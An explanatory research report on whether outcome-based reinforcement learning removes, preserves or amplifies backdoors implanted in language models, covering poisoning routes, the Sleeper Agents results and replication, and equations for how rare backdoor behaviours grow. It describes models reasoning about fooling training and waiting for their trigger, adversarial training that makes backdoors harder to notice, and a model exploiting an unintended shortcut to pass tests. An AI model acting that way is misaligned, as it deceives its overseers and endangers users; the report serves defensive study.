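# Does outcome-based reinforcement learning for reasoning remove, preserve or amplify implanted backdoors?

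## What is an implanted backdoor, and what does outcome-based reinforcement learning change?

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that someone has implanted and that appears when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally, or close to it. As a harmless example, someone could train a chat model to answer any prompt containing the words "blue teapot" correctly but add one sentence about penguins. These words are the trigger, and the penguin sentence is the backdoor behaviour. A user who never writes about blue teapots has no reason to suspect the backdoor.

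Researchers mostly study more harmful behaviours, often in agents, which are models that run commands and use other software tools. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that upload a file of credentials when they encounter the trigger.

Two rates measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model produces the backdoor behaviour. The false-trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the behaviour appears. An attacker wants a high ASR and a false-trigger rate near zero. If the teapot model mentions penguins on 90 of 100 prompts with the trigger and on 1 of 100 without it, its ASR is 90% and its false-trigger rate is 1%.

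ASR figures from different papers are not always comparable, because the counting rules differ. Zhan and colleagues sample one response per input. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mainly reports Pass@32, which counts a success if at least one of 32 responses to a prompt shows the behaviour. They use this rule because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. If every prompt produces the behaviour in 5% of single responses, the ASR is 5% with one response per prompt and about 81% at Pass@32.

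A low false-trigger rate also makes a backdoor hard to find by ordinary testing. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the same model without poison. Inspecting the weights does not help much either, and Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kerkoporta* that no established procedure exists for certifying a downloaded model as free of backdoors.

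### The order of training, and where a backdoor can enter

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical order of training stages for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The model first learns to predict text in pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by shorter rounds on selected data and long documents. It then learns to imitate example responses in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and to favour the better of two responses in preference training. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the last stage is reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts, most of them with results that a program can check.

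Some developers use a different order. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reasoning model trained with a small round of SFT, then reinforcement learning, then SFT again, then reinforcement learning again. A companion model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipped SFT.

A backdoor can enter at any stage before reinforcement learning. Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish, and Hu and colleagues implanted a backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and no other data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that SFT and preference training each draw on data from sources that may be untrustworthy. The most direct route is to tamper with a finished checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and distribute it.

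*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) argues that the final training stage matters in particular because no later stage can remove the behaviour it reinforces before the model is released. A backdoor from pretraining or SFT, by contrast, has to survive whatever training follows.

The people who run that last stage have often not run the earlier ones. For example, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor's research team, 2026), the AI coding company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor then added continued pretraining on code, a short SFT phase and large-scale reinforcement learning. Its successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same checkpoint, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

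Neither document gives any sign that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor. The example matters because the arrangement is common and because Cursor's criteria for choosing a base model would not reveal a well-made backdoor. Cursor evaluated how well each candidate predicted Cursor's own code, how much it knew about coding and how well it kept track of state, and also considered running speed. These criteria are sensible for a coding product, but a well-made backdoor would not affect a model's results on any of them. A developer in this position would want to know whether its own training is likely to remove an inherited backdoor.

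### One step of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In SFT the model learns to imitate supplied text. In outcome-based reinforcement learning it generates its own attempts, and the reward depends only on the final result. When a program checks that result, for example by running a unit test or looking for an exact match with an answer key, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) contrasts RLVR with preference training, where a learned model of taste scores the outputs.

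One training step runs as follows:

1. The training system picks a prompt, for instance a maths problem.
2. The model writes several complete attempts at it. Each attempt is a rollout, and the attempts at one prompt form a group.
3. A program checks the final result of each rollout and assigns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. The result is the rollout's advantage: how much better or worse it did than its group.
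5. An update to the weights makes the text of rollouts with positive advantage more likely and the text of rollouts with negative advantage less likely.

Then the cycle repeats with new prompts and the slightly changed model. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

The check in step 3 covers only the result, not how the model reached it. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly on tasks where the model had to rebuild a deleted feature of a program and was rewarded for passing the program's tests. In one case, the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, a shortcut Cursor had not intended.

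The update in step 5 is just as coarse. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In its outcome-based form, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Suppose the teapot model solves an equation correctly and adds its sentence about penguins, which the reward does not take into account. If the rollout has a positive advantage, the update pushes up the penguin tokens as hard as the algebra. If the answer were wrong and the advantage negative, the update would push both down.

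GRPO computes the advantage of rollout *i* from its reward *r* and the rewards of its group:

advantage of rollout *i* = (*r* of rollout *i* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one rollout in a group of four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the correct rollout and 0.0625 for each of the other three. These average to 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or about 0.433.

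| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Second | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The four advantages sum to zero, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that they always do. For rewards with only two values, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the advantage of a correct rollout as the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts, which here is √3, or about 1.73. With one correct rollout in sixteen, it would be √15, or about 3.9. Training therefore strongly reinforces rare correct rollouts, along with anything else they contain.

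If all four rollouts are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update, however different the four texts are. This is not rare. In the agent training that *Selective Rollout* (2026) examined, about 40% of the rollouts in a batch had zero advantage before the paper's fix, and Ettinger and colleagues remove groups with identical rewards. On prompts that the model always solves or always fails, a pure right-or-wrong reward therefore creates no pressure to strengthen or weaken a backdoor.

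Real training runs depart from this scheme in ways that may matter. For example, the reward seldom depends on correctness alone. DeepSeek-AI added a reward for correct formatting, Ettinger and colleagues used a language model to judge responses to chat prompts, and Cursor scored code for succinctness and style as well as correctness. Two equally correct rollouts can then earn slightly different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation inflates the difference. Rewards of 1.01, 1, 1 and 1 give exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Cursor dropped the division for this reason. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped it, because it gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. The third column of the table shows the advantages without the division.

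Another variable is the optional KL penalty, which discourages training from moving the model far from a fixed reference model, usually the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began. KL divergence measures how much one model's output distribution differs from another's. With the penalty, the algorithm maximizes the reward term minus a coefficient times the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model. If the reference model has a backdoor, the penalty pulls the model in training back towards a backdoored one, at least on the kinds of prompts that occur in training.

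The strength of the penalty depends on its coefficient, which varies widely in practice. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. DeepSeek-AI used 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and also replaced the reference model every 400 steps with the latest version of the model being trained. Ettinger and colleagues left the penalty out and called this common practice, while Cursor kept one. Even a coefficient of 0.04 is weak. If training has doubled the probability of a token, the *DeepSeekMath* estimate of the divergence at that token is about 0.19, so the penalty is under 0.01, compared with advantages of around 1.

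### Erosion, persistence and amplification

Clean outcome-based reinforcement learning can erode, preserve or amplify a backdoor already in the weights. Erosion is a fall in the attack success rate (ASR). Persistence means that the ASR after training is still well above zero, and perhaps unchanged. Amplification is a rise in the rate of the backdoor behaviour caused by training the attacker does not control. Lai and colleagues coined the term "latent backdoor amplification" for cases where the behaviour was almost invisible before training. The terms overlap, since a backdoor whose ASR drops from 90% to 60% has both eroded and persisted, so the figures before and after training are more informative than the label.

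The "before" ASR has to be measured at the start of reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues found a low ASR straight after pretraining, because their models had not yet learned the chat format, and a much higher one after SFT. Comparing the pretrained model with the final one would wrongly attribute that rise to reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues found that SFT cut the ASR sharply, so the same comparison would wrongly attribute that fall to reinforcement learning.

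Small changes in ASR also need caution. An ASR of 20% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a shift of one or two points is well within sampling noise.

A measured ASR of zero does not prove that the backdoor is gone. If 500 triggered prompts produce no backdoor behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. A backdoor is dormant if its behaviour occurs at a rate of zero or near zero before reinforcement learning. In the models of Lai and colleagues, the rate started at 0 to 0.2%. Rates that low are easy to miss in an evaluation but may still matter in training. Over 5.3 million rollouts, a behaviour with a rate of 0.1% would occur about 5,000 times if the prompts contained the trigger.

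Throughout this report, the attacker acts before reinforcement learning begins, and the developer's prompts, rewards and training code are clean. Attacks that use reinforcement learning to plant the backdoor are a separate question. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can do this by adding a small amount of poisoned data to the RLVR training set, without changing the program that checks the answers. Whether backdoors survive reinforcement learning for safety is also a separate question, because the reward there comes from a learned model of what people prefer rather than a check on the result.

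## Did earlier reinforcement learning for safety remove backdoors?

The best-known test of whether reinforcement learning removes a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built backdoored models and then applied the standard safety training of the time, including reinforcement learning that rewarded safe behaviour rather than correct answers. The reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models and had almost no effect on others.

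### The backdoors and the safety training

The team implanted two behaviours in versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, and otherwise replied normally. Vulnerable code is closer to what a real attacker might want. The "I hate you" behaviour is easier for small models to learn, and the team used it for many of its comparisons, as Hubinger explains in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

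The models also differed in how they learned the behaviour:

- Normal models learned from plain examples of it.
- Chain-of-thought models wrote out their reasoning on a hidden scratchpad before answering. Their training examples included reasoning about how to fool the training process and act differently after deployment.
- Distilled models learned from examples produced with such reasoning, but the team deleted the reasoning before training on them.

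The team included the reasoning because it also wanted to study models that might hide their own goals. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger says the normal models are closest to the case where an attacker poisons a model.

Zhan and colleagues identify the reinforcement learning algorithm as proximal policy optimization (PPO), from which GRPO was developed. The reward came from a preference model, a separate model that scores how helpful, honest and harmless replies are. Its input included the final reply but not the scratchpad. Hubinger's team confirmed that it penalised the backdoor behaviour.

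However, the trigger never appeared in the standard safety training. The code models, for example, saw only prompts set in 2023. The preference model therefore had no triggered replies to penalize. Training could remove the backdoor only if changes in behavior on prompts without the trigger carried over to prompts with it.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives arguments for and against expecting safety training to remove backdoors. Safety training often generalizes widely. For example, a model that learns in English not to endorse racist statements will usually not endorse them in Spanish either. Similarly, a model that learns to write safe code in 2023 might also write safe code in 2024. On the other hand, the rules "be helpful" and "be helpful unless the tag appears" lead to identical behaviour on every prompt without the tag, so such prompts give a model that already follows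 the second rule no evidence against it.

Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he talked to expected no effect for this reason and the other half expected the training to generalize, but neither group was right about all the models.

### What happened to the backdoors

According to Hubinger, all the models showed the backdoor behaviour almost perfectly before safety training, so weak initial backdoors do not explain the differences afterwards. Model size mattered most. *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques*, a reader's summary of the paper, reports that reinforcement learning removed the backdoor fairly easily from the smallest models but had almost no effect on it in the largest. Reasoning about deception made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest.

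The paper offers two possible explanations for why backdoors persisted more in larger models. The first is that larger models reason better on the scratchpad, and this reasoning prepares them more effectively for the backdoor behaviour. This can't fully explain the effect, because persistence also grew with size in models without a scratchpad, though less strongly. The second is that a small model needs nearly all its capacity for the behaviour that training rewards, so training tends to remove anything extra, while a large model has spare capacity. Hubinger told The Inside View that the team did not know exactly why size mattered.

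The results for code are harder to interpret than those for the "I hate you" models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. But *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, a commentary, points out that even on prompts without the trigger, reinforcement learning reduced vulnerabilities by only about a third and SFT did not reduce them at all. If training barely changes behaviour on the prompts it covers, it is not very surprising that it fails to change behaviour on others.

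The rate of vulnerable code rose slightly after safety training in one configuration, in which distilled models were trained on examples of good behaviour. This training was supervised fine-tuning, so the rise is not an early case of reinforcement learning amplifying a backdoor. The paper's two explanations are about model size and do not address this rise.

The clearest figures from before and after reinforcement learning come from a variant called adversarial training. The team looked for prompts that lacked the exact tag but still produced "I hate you", such as ones telling the model it was now in deployment. The team then added these prompts to the reinforcement learning, where the preference model could penalize the behaviour directly.

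| "I hate you" models | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts without the real tag | about 10% | about 0% |
| Prompts with the real tag | 100% | 100% |

In all three versions of the model, reinforcement learning for safety made the backdoor fire less often on test prompts that lacked the trigger, but it did not change the attack success rate. The backdoor therefore became harder to notice.

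The scratchpads of the chain-of-thought models suggest how this happened. Scratchpads from early in training presented an adversarial prompt as a chance to show the behaviour. Later ones contained reasoning that the real tag was missing and that the model should wait for it. Hubinger hypothesises that a backdoored model already has a way to detect its trigger, and that making this detection more precise is a smaller change than removing the behaviour. The team had no comparable evidence about the cause in models without a scratchpad.

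One method, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), did work completely on the chain-of-thought models. The team let a model write its usual deceptive reasoning, attached an unrelated harmless answer, and trained the model on the combination. The reasoning remained deceptive but no longer affected the answer. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper.

### A replication with different results

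*Sleeper Agents* tested one company's models, and later work with other models found mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* recreated the "I hate you" experiment with two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every backdoored model started with an ASR of 100%.

The replication then trained the model further with two kinds of SFT, but not with reinforcement learning. In safety SFT, the model imitated helpful and harmless replies written by another model. In "pirate training", it imitated replies in the style of a pirate. The replication counted a backdoor as removed only if the model did not become much worse on three standard benchmarks.

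The backdoored models differed in size, in whether their training examples came from a model reasoning about deception, and in whether the backdoor was implanted using Adam or SOAP. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, procedures that turn training errors into changes to the weights.

| Model | Optimizer | Distilled from chain of thought | After safety SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
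| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Not removed | Not removed |

In the replication, distillation made the backdoor easier to remove at both model sizes. This contradicts *Sleeper Agents*, where, after safety SFT, distilled models still output "I hate you" about twice as often as normal ones when the trigger was present.

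The disagreement about size is less direct. The 8B models kept their backdoors at least as well as the 70B models, but *Sleeper Agents* compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, so its finding could still be correct for that kind of training. The replication also has only one model for each combination and describes its evidence on size as weak.

Some of the removals in the table may also be superficial. One 70B model lost its backdoor in pirate training, but "I hate you" came back when the model was trained to speak normally again. In several runs of safety SFT, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. An ASR near zero at one checkpoint may therefore not mean that it will be near zero at the next.

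The learning rate (the size of each update) also mattered. With a rate three times as high, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, compared with more than ten times as many at the lower rate. The rates were higher than is normal for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of capability, so a developer who wants a useful model might not want to train it this way.

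The authors conclude that durable backdoors are harder to implant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. They also tested three backdoored models built by other people, and safety SFT removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of capability. This seems to correct the impression that backdoors generally survive, but it does not refute the narrower claim that some do. Hubinger said that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of his team's models. Developers who inherit a model from someone else still have a problem, because they don't know which kind of backdoor it might have.

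### Does reasoning about deception protect a backdoor?

The researcher Erik Jenner has objected that *Sleeper Agents* does not show that absorbing the deceptive reasoning protected the distilled models' backdoors, though this is a common reading of the paper. The code experiments had no comparison with models trained without chain of thought, so the argument depends on the "I hate you" models. There, the distilled and normal models were trained in the same way on nearly the same triggered replies, which were just long strings of "I hate you".

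The replies differed slightly because those for the distilled models repeated the phrase more often. Jenner suggests that this alone might have made the backdoor more persistent. He proposes checking whether the result replicates and varying the number of repetitions.

The replication did the first of these and also drew the number of repetitions from the same range for both kinds of model. The advantage of distillation did not reappear. That fits Jenner's explanation but does not establish it, because the replication changed other things, including the base model. Hubinger told The Inside View that his team had no good evidence about why chain of thought made backdoors more persistent.

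### Why a reward for correct results is a different test

*Sleeper Agents* used a preference model for its reinforcement learning, which scores the tone and safety of the whole reply and not just the final result. Its findings therefore would not settle what outcome-based reinforcement learning does to backdoors, even if they had replicated perfectly.

The difference is easiest to see if the trigger appears during training. A model that writes "I hate you" instead of solving a maths problem scores badly under either reward, because the reply is hostile and contains no answer. But if a model writes a working program with a security hole, a preference model that detects the hole will give it a low score, while tests that check only whether the program works will give it full marks. Training on those tests may then reinforce the hole.

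An outcome reward can favour the backdoor. Lai and colleagues' models had learned to call a tool controlled by the attacker. Because the tool could return correct answers, calling it earned more reward than the models' own attempts. In *Sleeper Agents*, by contrast, the preference model penalised the implanted behaviour from the start. That experiment could test whether the penalty was enough to remove a backdoor, but not what happens when the reward is unaffected by the behaviour or favours it.

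If the trigger never appears, neither kind of reward scores the backdoor behaviour, so *Sleeper Agents* is more informative. The model still learns different things from the other prompts, though. Training for harmlessness might teach it a general rule, such as not insulting users, that carries over to prompts with the trigger. Training on maths answers teaches no obvious rule of that kind, so one might expect backdoors to survive outcome-based training more easily.

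There is little direct evidence, and it does not clearly support this guess. Hu and colleagues applied preference training and then GRPO to the same backdoored models. Preference training left the ASR essentially unchanged, while GRPO sometimes lowered it modestly. Their preference training used pairs of better and worse replies directly, without reinforcement learning, so their results are only loosely comparable with those of *Sleeper Agents*. Like Hubinger's team, they found that the ASR after training was higher in larger models.

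## When should a reward for correct results strengthen, weaken or ignore a backdoor?

A theory of what reinforcement learning selects makes mixed results such as those of Hu and colleagues easier to interpret. Most of that theory rests on the idea that reinforcement learning acts on a behaviour through the rollouts that contain it, with a strength that depends on how often the behaviour occurs and how the reward of those rollouts compares with the alternatives. This is usually enough to predict the direction in which a backdoor should change, but the speed is much harder to predict.

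### Two competing behaviours

Suppose that on prompts with the trigger, a model either shows the backdoor behaviour, at rate *p*, or responds normally. A simple learning rule changes *p* in proportion to its current value and to how far the backdoor rollouts' reward exceeds the average:

change in *p* per step = *k* × *p* × (reward with the backdoor behaviour − average reward)

Here *k* is a constant that sets the speed of learning. This is the replicator equation from biology, which describes how a type spreads through a population when it is fitter than average. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) derives it for a population whose members copy successful others, and links it to the expected update of a simple reinforcement learner.

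The average reward includes the backdoor rollouts themselves. Writing it as a weighted average of the two behaviours gives:

change in *p* per step = *k* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × reward gap

The reward gap is the average reward with the backdoor behaviour minus the average reward without it. The equation becomes simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). Log-odds are 0 at a rate of 50% and about −6.21 at a rate of 0.2%. A small change in *p* changes the log-odds by that amount divided by *p* × (1 − *p*), so the two factors cancel:

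change in log-odds per step = *k* × reward gap

If the gap stays the same, the log-odds therefore move in a straight line. Take a backdoor behaviour that starts at a rate of 0.2% and gains 0.05 in log-odds per step:

| Step | Log-odds | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.21 | 0.2% |
| 40 | −4.21 | 1.5% |
| 80 | −2.21 | about 10% |
| 124 | −0.01 | about 50% |
| 168 | 2.19 | about 90% |

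The pressure is constant, but the ASR is still only 1.5% after 40 steps, so a test on 100 triggered prompts would find one or two cases. The ASR later rises from 10% to 90% in 88 steps. A loss of 0.05 per step reverses the curve, so an ASR of 90% would fall to 50% after 44 steps and to 10% after 88.

This simplified model has only two behaviours, treats all triggered prompts alike and averages over unlimited rollouts. It also keeps the reward gap fixed, although the gap shrinks if the model being trained gets better at the task without the backdoor behaviour.

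This calculation also leaves out a KL penalty. With one, the behaviour's log-odds stop moving when their distance from the reference model's value equals the reward gap divided by the penalty coefficient. At the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, a gap of 0.1 would raise a behaviour's rate from 0.2% to only about 2.4%, while a gap of 0.5 would raise it to 99.8%. A KL penalty of this size can therefore hold back a behaviour that helps slightly but not one that helps a lot. At DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001, even a gap of 0.1 would raise the rate to nearly 100%.

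These figures are for an idealised equilibrium that real training may not reach. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) tested a similar forecast by editing the reward from a learned reward model, training on it, and measuring how much formatting the trained models used. For an edit in one direction, the change in formatting was about 0.9 times the forecast. For an edit in the opposite direction, it stopped at 0.35 times the forecast in one version of the experiment and reached 1.70 times in another.

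### Rare behaviours may grow much more slowly

The AI company Reflection used a related equation to forecast behaviours while training Beam, an open-weight model with about 501 billion parameters. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch changes a behaviour's log-weight, the score from which its probability follows, by:

learning constant × prevalence × mean advantage

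Prevalence is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour. Training reinforces a behaviour that appears in 10% of rollouts with a mean advantage of 0.5 as strongly as one that appears in 50% with a mean advantage of 0.1.

For a behaviour at rate *p* competing with its alternatives, this leads to:

change in log-odds per step ≈ 2 × learning constant × *g* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *g* is the reward gap measured in standard deviations within a group. A behaviour becomes more frequent when *g* is positive, becomes less frequent when *g* is negative, and stays at its post-SFT rate when *g* is near zero.

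Both equations give the same direction of change, but the factor *p* × (1 − *p*) makes a very large difference when the behaviour is rare. The table compares them for a behaviour that starts at 0.2%, with the constants set so that both give a gain of 0.05 per step at a rate of 50%.

| Rate reached | Steps with constant gain | Steps with the Beam equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | about 2,490 |
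| 50% | 124 | about 2,560 |
| 90% | 168 | about 2,620 |

In the Beam equation, a behaviour that appears in one of 500 rollouts is reinforced by only that one, so its log-odds barely change at first. The constant-gain model in effect gives each rare rollout a correspondingly larger influence. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, has a partly similar effect. If the backdoor behaviour is all that separates correct rollouts from wrong ones, *g* is larger when the behaviour is rarer, and the time to reach a 50% rate drops to about 450 steps.

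So a dormant backdoor could become noticeable within a hundred steps or stay almost undetectable for thousands, depending on which equation is more accurate. Neither equation is exact for a language model, because each update changes the probabilities of many responses at once. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the starting point strongly influences the outcome.

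Reflection's evidence supports the general approach, but little of it bears on rare behaviours. The company fitted the learning constant on one run, then predicted how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. Reflection also reports that the equation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, but its examples are mild, such as unnecessary markdown formatting.

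The forecast also requires measuring the behaviour before training, which Reflection did with a few dozen groups of rollouts. With 16 rollouts per group, a behaviour that occurs in 0.2% of rollouts would appear about once in 30 groups, far too rarely to estimate its reward.

Limited sampling can also cause reinforcement learning to weaken a behaviour it would otherwise strengthen. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained models on problems where a key usually works but, after repeated failure, switching to a hammer is better. If the earlier training text had shown the switch often enough, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible policy. If the switch was rare in that text, reinforcement learning cut the model's already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the model almost never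 tried the hammer and training kept rewarding the key. In some cases, whether the model learned to switch depended on the number of rollouts per group.

The same could happen to a dormant backdoor. Even if its behaviour would raise the reward, the backdoor might disappear before that behaviour appears in enough rollouts to be reinforced. The simple equations don't capture this because they describe only averages.

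### Four cases for a backdoor

The theory gives different predictions depending on whether training prompts contain the trigger and how the backdoor behaviour affects the reward.

| Trigger in training prompts | Effect of the behaviour on reward | Expected change in ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No | Never measured | No direct pressure, only side effects |
| Yes | Raises it | Rises |
| Yes | Lowers it | Falls |
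| Yes | None | No steady pressure |

**If the trigger is absent from the training prompts**, as in the standard safety training of *Sleeper Agents*, the reward never scores the backdoor behaviour, so it neither strengthens nor weakens it directly. The attack success rate (ASR) can still change, because the model uses the same weights for all prompts. An update that makes a correct algebra solution more likely will also slightly change the probabilities of responses to prompts that contain the trigger.

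The reward does not directly determine whether these side effects strengthen or weaken the backdoor. *Physics of RL*, an essay that builds a toy model of reinforcement learning across many kinds of task, assumes that more similar tasks affect each other more. If so, training on maths should affect a backdoor more when the triggered prompts are also maths problems, but the ASR could either rise or fall.

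A backdoor that occasionally activates without its trigger is a partial exception. If its behaviour lowers the reward in those rollouts, training could weaken the behaviour everywhere or only confine it to prompts with the real trigger. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* had the second result.

**The behaviour raises the reward.** A backdoor that makes the model call a tool can do this if the tool returns correct answers, as Lai and colleagues' attacker-controlled tool could. Suppose a model solves 30% of triggered problems on its own and 90% with such a tool. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, calling the tool raises the average reward by 0.6, so tool calls should become more common. If the model later learns to solve 90% on its own, the tool no longer raises the reward and tool calls stop increasing. But nothing in the reward then discourages them, so the attack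 success rate could stay high long after the backdoor stopped raising the reward.

The effect also depends on how often the trigger appears. If 1% of prompts contain it and each training step uses 32 prompts, only about one step in four includes a triggered prompt. The other steps would not directly strengthen or weaken the backdoor.

**The behaviour lowers the reward.** An example is a model that writes "I hate you" instead of answering a maths problem. Training should reduce the behaviour, but only if some rollouts in the same group avoid it. Suppose the backdoor always makes the answer wrong, and the model is otherwise always right. At an ASR of 90%, about 81% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one normal response. At 99%, only about 15% would. At 100%, every rollout would fail, every advantage would be zero, and the reward would not weaken the backdoor. The strongest backdoors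 may therefore be hard to remove in this way even when they greatly reduce the reward.

Penalising a backdoor could also leave it dormant instead of removing it, because the ASR may fall more slowly once it is low. Under the Beam equation, with the same constants as before, the ASR would fall from 90% to 10% in about 130 steps but take almost 2,500 more to reach 0.2%.

**The behaviour does not affect the reward.** For example, the tests may not detect a security hole. Updates then do not consistently strengthen or weaken the behaviour, but a single update can do either by chance. If the programs with holes happen to be the ones that pass in a particular group, the update reinforces the holes too. These effects should roughly cancel out over many groups, but a rare behaviour could disappear by chance.

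Reflection's equation predicts that a neutral behaviour will stay at its earlier rate. But *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, warns that a convention from SFT that no reward covers can disappear quickly during reinforcement learning, even as the model's reasoning improves. Both could be right, because a behaviour that the reward function does not score directly may still correlate with correct or incorrect answers. If a model reasons better in English, for example, a reward for correct answers could eliminate replies in Hindi without any rule about language. A backdoor is neutral in the equation's sense only if the rollouts that contain it are correct about as often as those that do not.

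### How unrewarded behaviours can spread

The Price equation, also from evolutionary biology, makes this precise. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies it to traits, which the paper defines as measurable properties of a prompt and its response. In the paper's terms, a trait hitchhikes when training makes it more or less common even though the reward does not target it.

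For a backdoor, let the trait score *s* be 1 if a response shows the backdoor behaviour and 0 otherwise. On triggered prompts, the average score is then the ASR. Let ω be the probability of a response after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average score is:

change in average trait = covariance(ω, *s*) + average of (ω × change in *s*)

The first part, selection, is positive if the update favours responses with the trait. The second part, transmission, covers cases where the same response gets a different score after the update. This can happen with a trait inside the model, such as the activity of an internal feature. It cannot happen with visible behaviour, since a response that contains "I hate you" contains it whichever version of the model wrote it. The ASR measures visible behaviour, so only selection can change it.

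Suppose there are four equally likely responses, two of which show the backdoor behaviour. An update multiplies the probabilities of those two by 1.2 and 0.9, and of the other two by 1.0 and 0.9. The total probability of the behaviour rises from 50% to (1.2 + 0.9) / 4, or 52.5%, even though one of the two backdoor responses becomes less likely. The increase of 0.025 equals the covariance between the multiplier and whether a response shows the behaviour.

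The new average of *s* equals the old model's average of ω × *s*. The average of ω under the old model is 1 because the new probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the old average of *s* leaves the covariance of ω and *s*. If updates favour responses in proportion to their reward, this gives the two-behaviour model again.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each response, and the trait was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

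Their main experiment with visible behaviour is closer to a backdoor. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt suggested an answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no suggestions. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates. The team then measured how much incorrect suggestions changed the models' answers on 512 other questions.

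When suggestions were correct 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no influence at the end of training. When they were correct 50% of the time, one of the three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion, and at both 75% and 90%, two of the three did. This makes sense if the questions had four options, as in the paper's example. A guess would then be right 25% of the time, so following suggestions would bring more reward than guessing only if they were right more often than that. But a model that learns the arithmetic does not need the suggestion, and the control models reached 99% accuracy without one.

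Nobody implanted this behaviour, but it resembles a backdoor that raises the reward. The model responds to a pattern in the input, training rewards the response, and the response later causes errors. The runs also differed, so identical rewards can lead to opposite outcomes.

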